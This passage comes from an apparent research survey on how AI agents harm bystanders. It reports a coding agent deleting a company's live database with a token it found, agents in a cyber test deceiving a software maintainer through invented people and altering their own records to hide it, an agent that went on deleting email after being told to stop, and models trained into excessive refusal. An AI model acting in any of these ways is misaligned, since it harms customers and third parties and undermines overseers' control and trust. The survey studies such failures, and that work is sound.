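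The drop from 40% to 10% is large. The comparison with the other two methods is less certain, because their printed formulas look wrong. The difference reward compares the current penalty with a robot's worst alternative instead of its best. The considerate reward adds the other robots' share of the penalty to a robot's reward instead of subtracting it. These may be misprints, but if the code uses the same formulas, both methods were at a disadvantage.

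### Choosing actions together

Robots that can communicate may not need to divide the blame. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that paint and receive a penalty of 5 if more than one enters a narrow corridor, or 10 if a person is nearby. Each robot learns its own task and discards any action that would lose too much task reward. Neighbouring robots then share their remaining actions and choose the combination with the best joint value, so one robot can go through the corridor while the other goes round.

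In a test with six robots pushing boxes across noisy floors, robots that coordinated removed about 60% of the side effects. Robots that split the penalty equally and learned separately removed about 50% and gave up more of their task reward. Robots that learned separately but each received their own penalty from an idealised source generally removed the fewest side effects. This suggests that a robot may need to know both its own share of the responsibility and what the others will do.

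RECON's results are more favourable to individual penalties, but neither paper compared the two methods directly. Choudhury and colleagues used four to seven robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that the coordination step becomes intractable in large teams.

Giving every agent the same penalty can also leave a team stuck. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) describe three robots carrying one load towards an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways to get the load past it, while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the load doesn't move.

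One method for teams of robots calculates how much a safety violation would change if each robot altered its action slightly, and divides the penalty among them in proportion. If these sensitivities are 3, 1 and 1, the first robot receives 60% of the penalty. In load-carrying tests, teams trained this way finished safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods. However, the calculation uses only the size of a robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that is holding the load away from an obstacle could receive the largest share.

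### Favours between language-model agents

Agents can also cause harm together when nobody has given them a shared task. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two language-model agents in a shared code repository. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other agent owns. The requester is supposed to ask a reviewer, but after two warm-up tasks the reviewer stops responding. The owner can still edit the file but earns nothing for helping. The researchers call such an edit a *favour*.

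Other teams use the same files but aren't part of the conversation. In one task, the requester needs to fetch 1,000 records per page, but the shared limit is 100. Raising the shared limit breaks another team's service, while adding a separate limit for the requester doesn't. The requester can't edit the file and the owner has no need of its own to change it, so the damage usually requires both of them.

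The table gives results for four models. Half the tasks were traps like this one, and the harm rates cover only favours on those tasks. In one version of the warm-up, the agents could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. In the other, every change was safe.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, safe warm-up | Harm rate | Tasks with a favour, warm-up with rejections | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
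| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 49.7% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 70.3% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 75.2% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 1.4% |

Every trap had a safe solution, and Claude-Sonnet-5.5 almost always found one when it did a favour. The other three models did less harm if they had seen the reviewer reject harmful changes, even after the reviewer was gone.

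Choudhury and colleagues then tested ways to reduce the harm, using GPT-6-Luna on 200 trap tasks per condition. The counts of harmful and safe favours are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the agents received | Favours | Harm rate | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| A penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | **34** | 107 |
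| A report on the files that caused the damage | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| The same report, with the exact change responsible | 87.0% | **20.7%** | 36 | **138** |

The penalty took 10 points from everyone in the conversation for each test that an absent team failed, without dividing the blame. It halved the number of harmful favours, but partly by discouraging help. In one case, the owner had no objection to a harmless change but left it to the reviewer, who never replied.

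Feedback that identified the exact change led to about as many harmful favours as the penalty did, but 31 more safe ones. The less detailed report did almost as well, perhaps because it already listed the files responsible and who had edited them. The difference between 42 and 36 harmful favours could easily be due to chance.

The experiment can't show that information generally works better than a penalty. The penalty came with a running record of the points lost, and the feedback came with an instruction to take other teams' failures into account. An agent without that instruction might have ignored the feedback, since its own score didn't depend on it.

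Some simpler measures changed the number of favours more. When the reviewer was always available, favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, and the requester's success rate rose from 54% to 93%. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed also stopped the favours, but left the requester stuck whenever the reviewer was away. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut favours from 86% to 61% and left the harm rate almost unchanged. Owners saw the requests in the shared channel and acted on them anyway.

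### When nobody controls all the agents

RECON assumes that the robots cooperate and a central monitor knows the joint penalty and can give each robot its share. Two companies using the same corridor may not accept such a monitor, and each would have a reason to reduce its own blame. RECON's formula makes this fairly easy because a robot with fewer alternatives receives less blame. If robot A's owner took away its small shelves, leaving it no alternative, its share would fall from 5.9 to 4.2 and B's would rise from 4.1 to 5.8.

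A different formula might prevent this but have other faults. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several methods and concludes that none is best, because desirable properties conflict. It also points out that blame could depend on whether an agent followed the rules rather than on the outcome. That might suit companies that share a building, since they could agree in advance on who has right of way.

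Saisubramanian and colleagues left open how a team should use one agent's ability to reverse another's side effects. Suppose a delivery robot leaves mud on a floor and a cleaning robot can remove it. The mud counts as permanent if the penalty is based only on the delivery robot's abilities, and as minor if it is based on the whole team's. The second is more accurate, but someone may slip before the cleaner arrives. If ten delivery robots all plan as though the cleaner were available, it won't keep up, and the team will have created a new joint side effect.

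Some harms are visible only in aggregate. Suppose several companies together send 200 delivery robots down a street every night, and the residents can sleep through 150 but not 200. Each company's records show only a modest number of quiet trips. Removing one robot wouldn't help, so comparing each robot's actions with inaction would attribute the harm to none of them.

Splitting the blame equally may not help either. If the joint penalty is 100, each robot's share is 0.5. A robot that would lose 1 point by taking a detour will keep using the street if it weighs that loss against its share. Yet if 50 robots took the detour, they would lose 50 points in total and prevent a harm of 100. A limit on the number of robots per night would solve this, but only if somebody can count every company's robots and enforce the limit.

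## What do language-model agents do to people outside the task?

Most of the agents described so far have only a few possible actions, and the people they affect are in the same room or street. A *language-model agent* acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs to edit a file, send an email or make a payment. Those programs return the results to the model as text.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 tools that developers made public between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of downloads going to tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65%. Download counts don't show how often agents called the tools. About 90% of downloads were for software development.

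Methods from gridworlds are hard to apply to language-model agents. Relative reachability averages over every state of the world, and nobody can list the states of a company's computer systems. The set of actions is also open-ended. Stein describes tools as defining what an agent can do, but an agent with a command line can run almost any program, so what it can do also depends on which passwords and keys it finds. The agent also can't see the people it affects. The cafeteria robot could detect a diner in its path, whereas an agent that deletes a booking sees at most a line in a table.

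### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database gives 24 April 2026, a Friday, as the date on which a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He describes these steps:

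1. The agent was doing a routine job in the *staging* environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a login detail that didn't match, and chose to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from a hosting company called Railway.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
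4. The token gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a delete request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database and its backups. The newest copy that Crane could still find was three months old.
6. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

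The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. He disputes Crane's claim that every token had full access, saying that narrower ones existed, though the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. He also says the backups only seemed to be lost, because Railway kept further copies elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides agree the data was recovered. Railway's chief executive said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

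The details about the staging job, the mismatched login and the scene at the rental counters come from Crane's account. He was in a dispute with Railway and had contacted lawyers, so he had some reason to stress the damage. But a booking system with no bookings would plausibly have caused what he describes.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The agent wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event and in answer to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

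If the explanation is right, though, the agent erred because it lacked a fact about the world, as the cars that stopped for seagulls did. An impact penalty based on the agent's own predictions would have been small, since it expected to delete only a test volume. Raising the penalty's weight would have helped only if it had also made the agent reluctant to delete test data.

### The owner's loss and other people's

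*Owner-Harm* (2026) defines an agent's *owner* as whoever deploys it, gives it access to resources and answers for its actions. Many of the best-known accidents harm only the owner, but when PocketOS lost its own data, its customers also lost the use of theirs.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (2026) describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared the folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar also reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent access to her email, and it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop.

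Third parties usually can't keep backups or restrict what an agent may touch, as its owner can, and they may not even find out that an agent was involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends another company's service millions of queries an hour, slowing it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose agent is sending it, so it has nobody to complain to. An agent that learns from its user's approval or corrections would not learn from this harm.

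The two kinds of harm differ in who relies on the data. The rental firms had stored their bookings with PocketOS, so an accident with PocketOS's storage affected them too.

### When a person stands between the agent and its goal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, usually on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such test, which AISI ran 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents broke the test's rules by acting against real people and organisations on the live internet.

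In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. Agents also sent messages and files to other people to get them to run harmful code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no real-world harm from them, although it says some attempts nearly succeeded.

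| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The run counts, derived from AISI's totals, suggest a rate of about one run in five for Mythos 5, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity.

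The conditions were also unusual. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional.

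The PocketOS agent harmed the rental firms by accident, and nothing in its task depended on them. By contrast, the other agent needed the maintainer's approval for its plan, so changing the maintainer's beliefs was a means to its goal. This is closer to the car that merges in front of drivers to make them brake. Predicting the maintainer's reaction more accurately would have made the agent better at deceiving them rather than more considerate.

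### How often agents overstep

Several benchmarks count cases where an agent does more than its user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap, such as an ambiguous request or an object that was easy to mistake for the right one. A program checked the tool-call log to see whether the agent had reached the goal and whether it had done only what the user authorised.

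*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures out-of-scope actions on harmless programming tasks. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), summarises results from 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites ClawsBench, a benchmark for agents that handle mail, calendars and documents.

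| Setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks with traps, 11 models (*Task Success Is Not Enough*) | an unauthorised action | 15.2% |
| The same, ambiguous requests only | an unauthorised action | 38.8% |
| The same, all other traps | an unauthorised action | 8.4% |
| Claude Code, with a statement of what it may touch (*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*) | an unrequested action | 0.0% |
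| Claude Code, without that statement | an unrequested action | 17.1% |
| Mock office services, ClawsBench (Kovalenko and Redchych) | an unsafe action | 7–33% |
| Cyber tests with open internet access (AISI) | an unsanctioned action on the live internet | 8% |

These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the designers chose situations where overstepping was likely. Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. On the office tasks, violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that reached the goal about equally often, so a buyer can't judge a model's safety by its success rate. Judging by the three rates, ambiguous requests made up less than a quarter of the tasks but produced more than half of the violations. Many of these agents would presumably have done better to ask for clarification.

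One sentence made the difference in the Claude Code result. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to a familiar kind of sentence instead of working out the limits from the task itself. That may be so, but the sentence also gives the agent useful information. A user who writes "change only the files in this folder" doesn't need to list each thing the agent should leave intact, because everything outside the folder is off limits. But the PocketOS agent sent a destructive command despite a written rule against doing so, so the 0.0% is unlikely to hold everywhere.

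*ScopeBench* (2026) puts agents under the most pressure to break the rules, because in each of its 30 security tasks they must either leave the permitted area or fail. It therefore treats its violation rates as upper bounds for tasks that also have a permitted solution. The agents in AISI's misconfigured runs also believed they couldn't reach their goal without leaving the permitted area.

Some harm is easy to miss because the task succeeds. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this *harmful success* and points out that a finished task may reassure the user that nothing went wrong.

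For bystanders, the larger gap is in what the benchmarks count. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines overeager behaviour as going materially beyond what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. This is a sensible test of obedience, but users can authorise things that hurt other people, often without realising it. An agent that emails 10,000 strangers because its user told it to hasn't exceeded its instructions. The owners who did favours in the shared repository may not have exceeded theirs either when they broke an absent team's service.

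### Training agents on what their tools do

Overman and Bayati's evaluator-based penalty, described earlier, has the form of an impact measure. Kovalenko and Redchych cite the same line of research but keep only its concern with reversibility. In EffectWorld, their simulated office, each tool has a label for its effect, and each label has a rule.

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | work out the date of "next Friday" | don't use it if you already know the answer |
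| Read | list emails | don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | move a calendar event | look at the current state first |
| Destructive | delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

A person writes the label, so nobody has to list states, choose a baseline or set a penalty weight. The labels also depend on consequences for people. Sending an email adds one message to a mailbox, which is trivial if measured by the number of files changed, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the recipient may have read the message by the time the sender regrets it.

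They trained small open models on examples of correct behaviour. The table gives the percentage of tasks that one of them, Qwen3-4B, completed successfully.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those in training | 53% | 99% |
| New kinds of task, with irrelevant tools added | 52% | 81% |
| An online shop with unfamiliar tools | 74% | 83% |

On the familiar tasks, the untrained model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. Training taught it to ask first, but this habit carried over only partly to the shop. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the model had tied the habit to particular tool names, and that adding effect labels to the new tools' descriptions helped only a little. This training therefore covers unfamiliar delete commands least well. The model PocketOS used was also far larger than the ones tested, and might generalise better.

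Training on examples of mistakes to avoid, in addition to examples of good behaviour, did not improve results. When the training data included standard refusals from public collections, a model's score on part of a benchmark of ordinary tool use fell from 88.0 to 31.4, because it had learned not to call tools at all. Removing the refusals brought the score back to 84.8. An agent that never acts avoids harming bystanders only by failing to do its task, as does a robot whose impact penalty is set too high.

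The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as destructive. But the mark is only a hint, so a service that receives a delete request can't assume the agent took the mark into account.

### Rules learned from past failures

Instead of labelling tools in advance, Dai and Wang (2027), in *AgentGuard*, condensed 461 records of coding agents going wrong into 15 rules. Each rule gives the situation, the forbidden action, any exceptions and a safe alternative. For example, if a test reveals a bug, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the user asked for the test to be corrected. Instead, it should fix the program and run the test again. Before each instruction, the agent loads only the rules that apply to that kind of work.

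The exceptions address a weakness of impact penalties, which discourage changes the task requires as well as unnecessary ones. But the rules contain no general measure of impact. They cover only the kinds of failure in the records, so they can't be relied on to prevent damage that nobody had thought of, which was the original hope.

Dai and Wang tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 other tasks, three times each with the rules and three times each without. Each task contained one step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, which is why the starting rate is so high.

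| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Task completed successfully | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Neither (calculated) | at least 9.3% | at least 38.3% |

Both published rates improved, so the agent didn't become safer just by doing less. But with the rules, at least 38% of runs contained no abnormal behaviour and still didn't succeed, as the last row shows. In some of these runs the agent probably just failed at the task, but Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main limitation of their method. Refusing a job annoys the user and fails to help anyone who depends on the result.

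The rules are also only text that the model reads, so they don't block a tool call or change the agent's permissions. Crane makes the same complaint about Cursor's instructions, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing".

### Permissions, confirmation and undo

An enforced limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. If the token in the PocketOS case had worked only in the staging environment, the agent could not have deleted the live database, whatever it guessed. Such a limit is a constraint of the kind discussed earlier, and it replaces the impact measure.

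The hard part is deciding what a token should restrict. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes can restrict a program to a single environment. Crane wanted tokens that also restrict what the program can do there. He had created his token to manage web addresses, and a token for managing the live system's addresses might still have allowed the deletion if it was restricted only by environment.

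Confirmation steps leave an action available but require a person to approve it first. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, OpenHands, which asks for confirmation before it continues, took substantially fewer unrequested actions than Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which have more permissive defaults. These products also differ in other ways, so confirmation may not account for the whole gap.

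Who writes the question also matters. If the PocketOS agent had asked "May I delete this staging volume?", Crane might well have said yes. Railway's system had a record that the volume was in the live environment, so a warning from Railway would have been more useful than one from the agent. Crane argues that the agent must not be able to give the confirmation itself, and suggests a text message or typing the volume's name, though an agent could easily automate the typing. Even when the user is well informed, the other people affected haven't been asked.

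Railway responded by making deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). In the language of impact measures, the old state stays reachable. Because the safeguard is in Railway's platform rather than in the agent, it protects people from every agent, including those whose owners have taken no precautions. The affected service may still go down in the meantime, and somebody has to notice the deletion within two days.

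An action can't be undone once it has reached a person, as when the maintainer has read a message from an invented colleague. AISI is therefore restricting its agents' internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, but it has not yet reported how well these measures work.

### Repairing the damage

An impact penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline gives an agent little reason to repair harm it has already caused, as in the example of the open front door. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) give the agent a new goal after it causes harm. It stops its original task and looks for the best way back to a safe state.

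To find out what makes a recovery plan best, researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. The researchers trained a model on these judgements and used it to choose among an agent's proposed plans. They tested it on 50 computer problems, such as exposed personal data and malicious programs.

Human judges preferred the results by 120 Elo points over those of an ordinary agent and by 45 over those of an agent that chose plans using a written list of criteria. On the usual Elo scale, these margins correspond to winning about 67% and 56% of comparisons, so the improvement over the written list is modest.

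When two people rated the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences over whose interests come first. An owner may want the service back within minutes, while a customer whose data leaked would rather it stay offline until someone finds the cause. A model trained on the average judgement cannot identify which of them it is serving.

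The method also assumes that something has already detected the harm. Detection was easy in the PocketOS case because the whole system stopped working. It would be much harder with the price-monitoring agent, whose owner sees nothing wrong. A repair can also come too late for the people affected. Railway recovered the bookings on Sunday, but the rental firms had needed them on Saturday morning.

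## Where do the approaches choose different actions?

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel down an office corridor. Lena, a bystander, is sitting on the floor sorting papers into piles, with an unclaimed empty box beside her. The robot can push the papers aside, crush the box, wait for Lena to clear a path, or take a longer route and open a heavy door that Lena also needs to get through.

This case is constructed. Nobody has run it as an experiment, and its numbers serve only to make the approaches disagree.

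| Option | Steps | Effect on Lena | Loss of the robot's own future options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Push the papers aside | 4 | −10 | 0 |
| B. Crush the box | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C. Wait | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D. Open the door | 9 | +7 | 0 |

The robot could have used the box for later deliveries, but it has no use for the papers. It loses one point per step, and every weight is 1. The next table gives the resulting sums, with the robot's choice in bold.

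| Approach | A | B | C | D | Choice if there is no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | −4 | **−3** | −7 | −9 | A |
| Penalty on lost own options | **−4** | −8 | −7 | −9 | A |
| Lena's gains and losses | −14 | −3 | −7 | **−2** | D |
| Lena's losses only | −14 | **−3** | −7 | −9 | C |
| Ban on altering anything without permission | not allowed | not allowed | **−7** | not allowed | C |
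| Cheapest option that leaves Lena's behaviour unchanged | not allowed | **−3** | −7 | not allowed | C |
| Projecting the robot's indifference onto Lena | −4 | **−3** | −7 | −9 | A |

Penalising the robot for losing its own options makes things worse for Lena. Without the penalty, the robot crushes the box and leaves her alone. The penalty makes crushing the box the second-worst action, so the robot pushes her papers aside instead.

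Four approaches lead to B, but they disagree if there is no box. In that case, a robot that counts Lena's losses waits, and so does one that has to leave her behaviour unchanged. A robot that considers only its task pushes the papers aside, and so does one that assumes Lena cares as little about them as it does.

### Whose options count?

Putting more weight on the robot's own options doesn't help Lena. The robot prefers A to B at any weight above 0.2, and it never switches to waiting, because pushing the papers aside leaves all its own options intact.

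Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that, without discounting, the simplest version of Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward is a special case of their own considerate reward, in which the acting agent's value functions replace other people's. Much of the disagreement between A and D therefore comes from whose values the designer puts into the shared formula.

A penalty based on the robot's own options can protect Lena if the robot's goals overlap with hers. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on several jobs, such as handling vases and cleaning, and then using what it has learned as auxiliary goals when it takes on a more ambitious job. If the delivery robot had once learned to file papers, mixing them up might reduce how well it could file them later, and a loss of more than 3 points would make it wait. But this works only for activities the designers thought to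 include.

An agent could also protect Lena's options directly. Yang and colleagues argue that measures of reachability can miss a loss of influence. If somebody else decides when a door opens, Lena may still end up on the other side, but nothing she does affects whether she gets there. In one of their gridworlds, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode, while the bystander kept trying to reach the goal.

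Their measure detects this kind of obstruction to someone's options, but it would probably miss much of the harm to Lena's work in option A. She can move around just as freely after the robot has mixed up her papers, and in their experiments the measure covered only the next three steps.

### Does help count?

The robot opens the door only if its designer counts Lena's gains and gives them enough weight. If the weight on her welfare is $\alpha$, D beats B when

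$$-9 + 7\alpha > -3$$

or $\alpha > 6/7$. At 0.8, the robot still crushes the box. If it counts only her losses, it never opens the door at any weight, because it gets no credit for doing so and waiting is two steps shorter.

Lindner and colleagues explain why an impact penalty handles helpful actions poorly. They divide the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task. An impact penalty approximates the second part by penalising changes according to their size. But changes can also be neutral or good, so they argue that the designer still has to specify some notion of value, as the column for Lena does here.

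Some approaches discourage the robot from helping. The ban rules out opening the door without permission, even though Lena would be glad of the help. A robot trained like Hirose and colleagues' robot would be penalised if opening the door changed her path, even if the new path was better for her. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in the robot's own abilities, so it would penalise D if the open door made later deliveries easier.

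There is a case for this caution, because the open door might let in a draught that scatters Lena's papers and loses her 1 point. The true total for D would then be −10, and a robot that expected her to gain 7 would have taken six more steps than B requires and left her worse off. Counting help is valuable when the robot has good reason to think the person wants it, but it adds another judgement that the robot can get wrong.

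### May the robot trade harm for reward?

While the box is there, the robot never chooses A, whatever weight it puts on Lena's losses, because crushing the box is quicker and doesn't affect her. Without the box, the choice depends on the weight. A robot that counts both her gains and her losses pushes the papers aside if $\alpha$ is below 5/17 (about 0.29) and otherwise opens the door. One that counts only her losses pushes them aside if $\alpha$ is below 0.3 and otherwise waits.

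Urgency can have the same effect as a low weight. Suppose there is no box and the robot now loses 5 points for each step. With $\alpha = 1$, the sums are −30 for A, −35 for C and −38 for D, so the robot pushes the papers aside. Under the ban, it still waits, like the hospital robot with a fixed limit on harm. If the robot's operator decides how urgent each delivery is, exaggerating the urgency would get every parcel through faster unless there is a ban.

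The slack method puts the limit on the task instead. Without the box, the quickest option takes 4 steps, so a slack of 3 lets the robot wait. With a slack of 2, it has to push the papers aside.

Counting gains also lets the robot trade one person's loss for another's gain. Suppose pushing the papers aside clears the way for Tom, who gains 13 points. The sum for A becomes −4 − 10 + 13 = −1, which is better than the sum for opening the door, so the robot pushes the papers aside and Lena loses so that Tom can gain. A robot that counts only people's losses has no reason to make this trade.

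Harm and help to the same person can cancel out too. Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's total loss of empowerment over time, and they prove that this total is positive if

$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

Some moves help the user at the bystander's expense, and $\eta$ is how many more of these the assistant makes than a reference assistant. The bystander loses at least $\delta_B$ from each such move and can gain at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ from everything else. If there are three such moves and each loses the bystander 2 units, the total loss is 6, so a bystander who can gain at most 5 is certain to be worse off overall. If the possible gains are 7, the proof no longer applies, and the bystander may have no net loss despite three separate losses.

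A sum for a single delivery also leaves out who lost out in earlier ones. Mohamed and colleagues gave their agents a running record of how well everyone had done in earlier episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that was already ahead. In the game where one agent has to pull a lever at a loss to itself, the agents with this record shared the job instead of leaving it to the same ones each time. A delivery robot that passes Lena every morning might need a similar record.

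### What does the robot need to know?

The robot in this example is given every number in the table, but a real robot would have to estimate them, and a small error can change its choice. If it estimates Lena's gain from the door at 5 instead of 7, D falls to −4 and the robot crushes the box.

Larger errors also occur. *EMOTE* (2023) tested a sympathy-based learner similar to that of Senadeera and colleagues. In one world, the learner wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having a door opened, so it opened the door less often. In another, it failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent. If the delivery robot made both mistakes, D would score −16 and A would score −4. The robot would then choose B, or A without the box, like the robot that projects its indifference.

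The learner was a baseline for a competing method, so these results may understate how well it can perform. But it also inferred some implausible rewards in Senadeera and colleagues' own experiments. *EMOTE* attributes at least part of the poor performance to how the learner rescales the rewards it infers.

Inference also requires suitable data. *Artificial Empathy* notes that inverse reinforcement learning typically uses labelled pairs of observations and actions, which restricts it to settings with plenty of data and clearly identifiable behaviour. A robot that passes Lena once has very little data about her behaviour.

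Projection avoids this problem, and total indifference to Lena's interests is only one of its possible results. The robot loses a point per step, so it may have learned the value of an open door from its own trips. If it projects that value onto Lena, it opens the door but still assigns no loss to pushing her papers aside. Bussmann and colleagues leave open how an agent should learn which kinds of reward apply to which other agents. Mohamed and colleagues say projection is most reliable for events like those the agent has experienced, so a robot that has never sorted papers might assign almost any value to their loss, not necessarily zero.

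The ban requires less information about Lena, but the robot can do better than waiting only if it has somebody to ask. Suppose it can ask one question and, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, picks the one that minimises its maximum regret. It then asks about the box, because it could lose at most 3 steps, compared with 4 if it asked about the papers. It never asks about the door, because that route is slower than waiting even with permission.

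The ban also relies on waiting being harmless, which is true here only by construction.

To leave Lena's behaviour unchanged, the robot has to predict what she will do. The table assumes that the robot can predict the hours she will spend re-sorting the papers. Hirose and colleagues' system looks only a few steps ahead and ignores people who aren't moving. Lena is sitting on the floor, so a robot trained this way might not count option A as a disturbance.

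Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that methods based on auxiliary goals and future tasks assume the agent represents its surroundings in enough detail to calculate its effects. If the robot's map records both the papers and the box as "obstacle", no penalty weight will make it treat them differently.

The last table compares the approaches, including the protection of other people's options.

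| Approach | Information needed | What it protects | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | the task reward | nothing outside the task | takes a harmful shortcut to save a single step |
| Penalty on lost own options | auxiliary goals and a baseline, such as the no-op | things the agent could use later | ignores losses that affect only other people |
| Others' gains and losses | others' values, on a common scale | others' welfare, including chances to help | acts on bad estimates; gives unwanted help; lets one person pay for another's gain |
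| Others' losses only | others' values and a baseline | what others already have | gives no reason to help |
| Others' options | what others can do and how their actions affect the world | their influence over what happens next | misses losses that leave people free to act |
| Projecting the agent's own rewards | the agent's own rewards and the other's situation | interests that both share | ignores needs that the agent doesn't have |
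| Ban on unapproved changes | what the agent may change, or somebody to ask | the present state of everything else | makes the task slow or impossible; rules out unrequested help |
| Unchanged behaviour | predictions of what people will do with and without the agent's action | people's present plans | discourages help; misses effects that the predictions leave out |
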